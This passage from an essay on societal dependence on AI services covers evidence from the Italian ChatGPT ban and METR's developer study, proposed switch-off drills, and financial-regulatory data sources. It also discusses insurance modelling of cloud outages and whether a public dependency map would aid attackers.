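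The early figure showing a dramatic drop in releases is the weakest evidence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found the drop only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their broader measures of output showed no clear change. Releases are also rare. About 2.4% of these developers made one on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points.

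*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study. It found that after losing access to ChatGPT, experienced developers completed slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing reported bugs. Novices became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's faulty code.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for novices. They argue that four days are too short to show the effect on software, which takes repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. This is plausible, because people may just put off work during a brief loss of AI, and what they can't do without it becomes clear when the loss lasts longer. But the studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the length of the period may not explain the whole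 difference in results.

These figures are weak evidence about dependence now. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and people mostly asked it questions instead of handing it whole tasks. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot still worked in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard, and anyone could get around the ban with software that hid their location. The ban therefore tested the loss of one supplier when substitutes were available. One would expect a small effect if a system copes well with such a loss, but that effect doesn't show how people would manage without any AI.

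### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into a newer problem when it tried to measure productivity by experiment. In a study that began in August 2025, 57 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one (METR, 2026). The study covered more than 800 tasks.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another never finished any of the tasks in which AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some people off.

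Developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate clearly differed from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment did not include the tasks that depended most on AI.

These developers were unwilling to do the work without AI, but most could presumably have done it more slowly. Still, the missing tasks bias the results, and any voluntary study of dependence will have the same problem. The people and tasks that would suffer most from losing AI are the most likely to stay out, so the study will make a system look more robust than it is.

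### Planned switch-off drills

A company can avoid that bias by switching off AI itself, at times that its staff don't choose. A hospital group with 20 clinics could run a drill in stages:

1. Block the main model for one clinic at the gateway, with notice, and check that requests reach the backup.
2. Repeat this without notice, at a busy hour.
3. Block the backup as well, so that doctors have to write notes by hand.
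4. Extend the manual period from an hour to several days.

At each stage, the group would record how many notes doctors finish, how late the notes are and how many contain errors. Choosing the clinics and dates at random would let the group compare clinics with and without AI on the same day. Only the longer drills would show whether a clinic still has enough staff for the manual process. Where a failed drill could hurt someone, the group should keep the AI running in the background and switch back to it as soon as waiting times pass a set limit.

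A similar exercise can test for hidden failures. The group adds known errors to a test copy of its records and measures how long reviewers take to notice them. This estimates $T$, the detection time in the earlier formula for exposure, without showing false notes to a doctor who is treating a patient.

Testing whether a backup provider has room for everyone requires many customers to switch in the same hour. If a provider has half the market and a tenth of its traffic moves, its rivals' load rises by about 10%, which should be safe at a quiet time. Organisers could then move a larger share of the traffic step by step and record the share at which delays begin.

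Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider requiring chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. Shelby explains that British rules require financial firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. An AI model that supports such a service falls under those rules like any other technology. A regulator could therefore ask for a switch-off drill without a new law, but it might need the providers' cooperation to run one across many firms.

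### Who could compel the data

The most useful starting point is in the European Union, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to supervisors. The standard form covers subcontractors behind critical services, how hard each supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has identified an alternative. The registers supply many of the arrows for a dependency graph and a first estimate of substitutability, but not traffic or spare capacity. Firms judge substitutability themselves, often without having tried to switch suppliers.

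EU supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then demand information directly from the supplier, including incident reports and the results of resilience tests. This information could include details no customer knows, such as shared sites and spare capacity. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud providers to be among those designated.

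Registers can also miss AI that is already in use. Shelby points out that AI governance teams and the teams that keep services running rarely share their records, so a model may pass a fairness review without anyone recording that a payment service depends on it. These powers also cover only finance. A supervisor could replace the invented network in Leytes' banking simulation with real register data, but no one could do the same for hospitals from these sources.

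Correlated losses give insurers a financial reason to ask for such data. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, treats a cloud outage as one of the main scenarios for testing cyber insurers. Lopez and Nkameni built a model of such an outage for a made-up portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized companies that use five cloud providers. They took much of the calibration from a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's:

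- The average interruption lasts two days, with five days as an alternative.
- One company in five has no backup that starts in time.
- For the others, the backup takes 2.1 days on average to start and then prevents 50–70% of further losses.

Two days is longer than any of the big accidental outages of 2025 but far shorter than the loss of Amazon's Gulf regions. The slow backups suit companies that rebuild their systems elsewhere, but not AI applications that can switch models in seconds.

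The figures for joint failures are the weakest part. One pair of providers has a 36% and a 22% chance of an interruption in a year, and a 16% chance that both have one, which is twice what it would be if their interruptions were independent. Lopez and Nkameni state that they assumed these values and did not estimate them. The 16% also includes years when the two interruptions are months apart, but a customer with a backup needs to know how often both providers are down at the same time, which status-page histories could show.

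Trout and colleagues write that insurers currently control these risks by excluding large failures at model providers and by capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars. An insurer that has excluded a loss has little reason to measure it. Better data may therefore have to come before insurers broaden their cover, or supervisors may have to require insurers to model the excluded losses anyway.

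### Whether a public map would help attackers

An accurate dependency graph would also help attackers choose targets. In the ten-node example, an attacker who picks a supplier at random stops 32.5% of use on average. One who targets the model with the most traffic picks A and stops 30%. One who has the full graph picks the cloud and stops 70%.

Defenders can use the same map to decide what to fix. If the developer of B also runs it on a second cloud, the worst single removal stops 30% of use instead of 70%. Publishing the map is therefore most dangerous when a weakness is slow to repair. A company can add a second DNS provider in days, but moving a large model to other data centres may take months.

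Keeping everything secret offers limited protection, because outsiders can already identify many large suppliers, and the attack on Dyn didn't require a map of dependencies. The information worth protecting is what outsiders can't easily observe, such as which rival models run in the same building, how much spare capacity remains at the busiest hour, and which login system gives access to all of a provider's regions.

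Supervisors could hold those details and publish the three curves without names. Removing names hides little when there are only three large cloud providers, so supervisors would also need to leave out the size of each individual loss. Customers need more than a curve but less than the whole map. If a bank asked, supervisors could tell it whether its two model providers share a site without revealing where the site is.

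Collecting the complete map in one place would create a new target for theft. Supervisors could reduce that risk by keeping each sector's data separate and deleting site details after the test. Separating the data would make it harder to see dependencies that cross sectors, such as a cloud region that serves both a city's banks and its hospitals.
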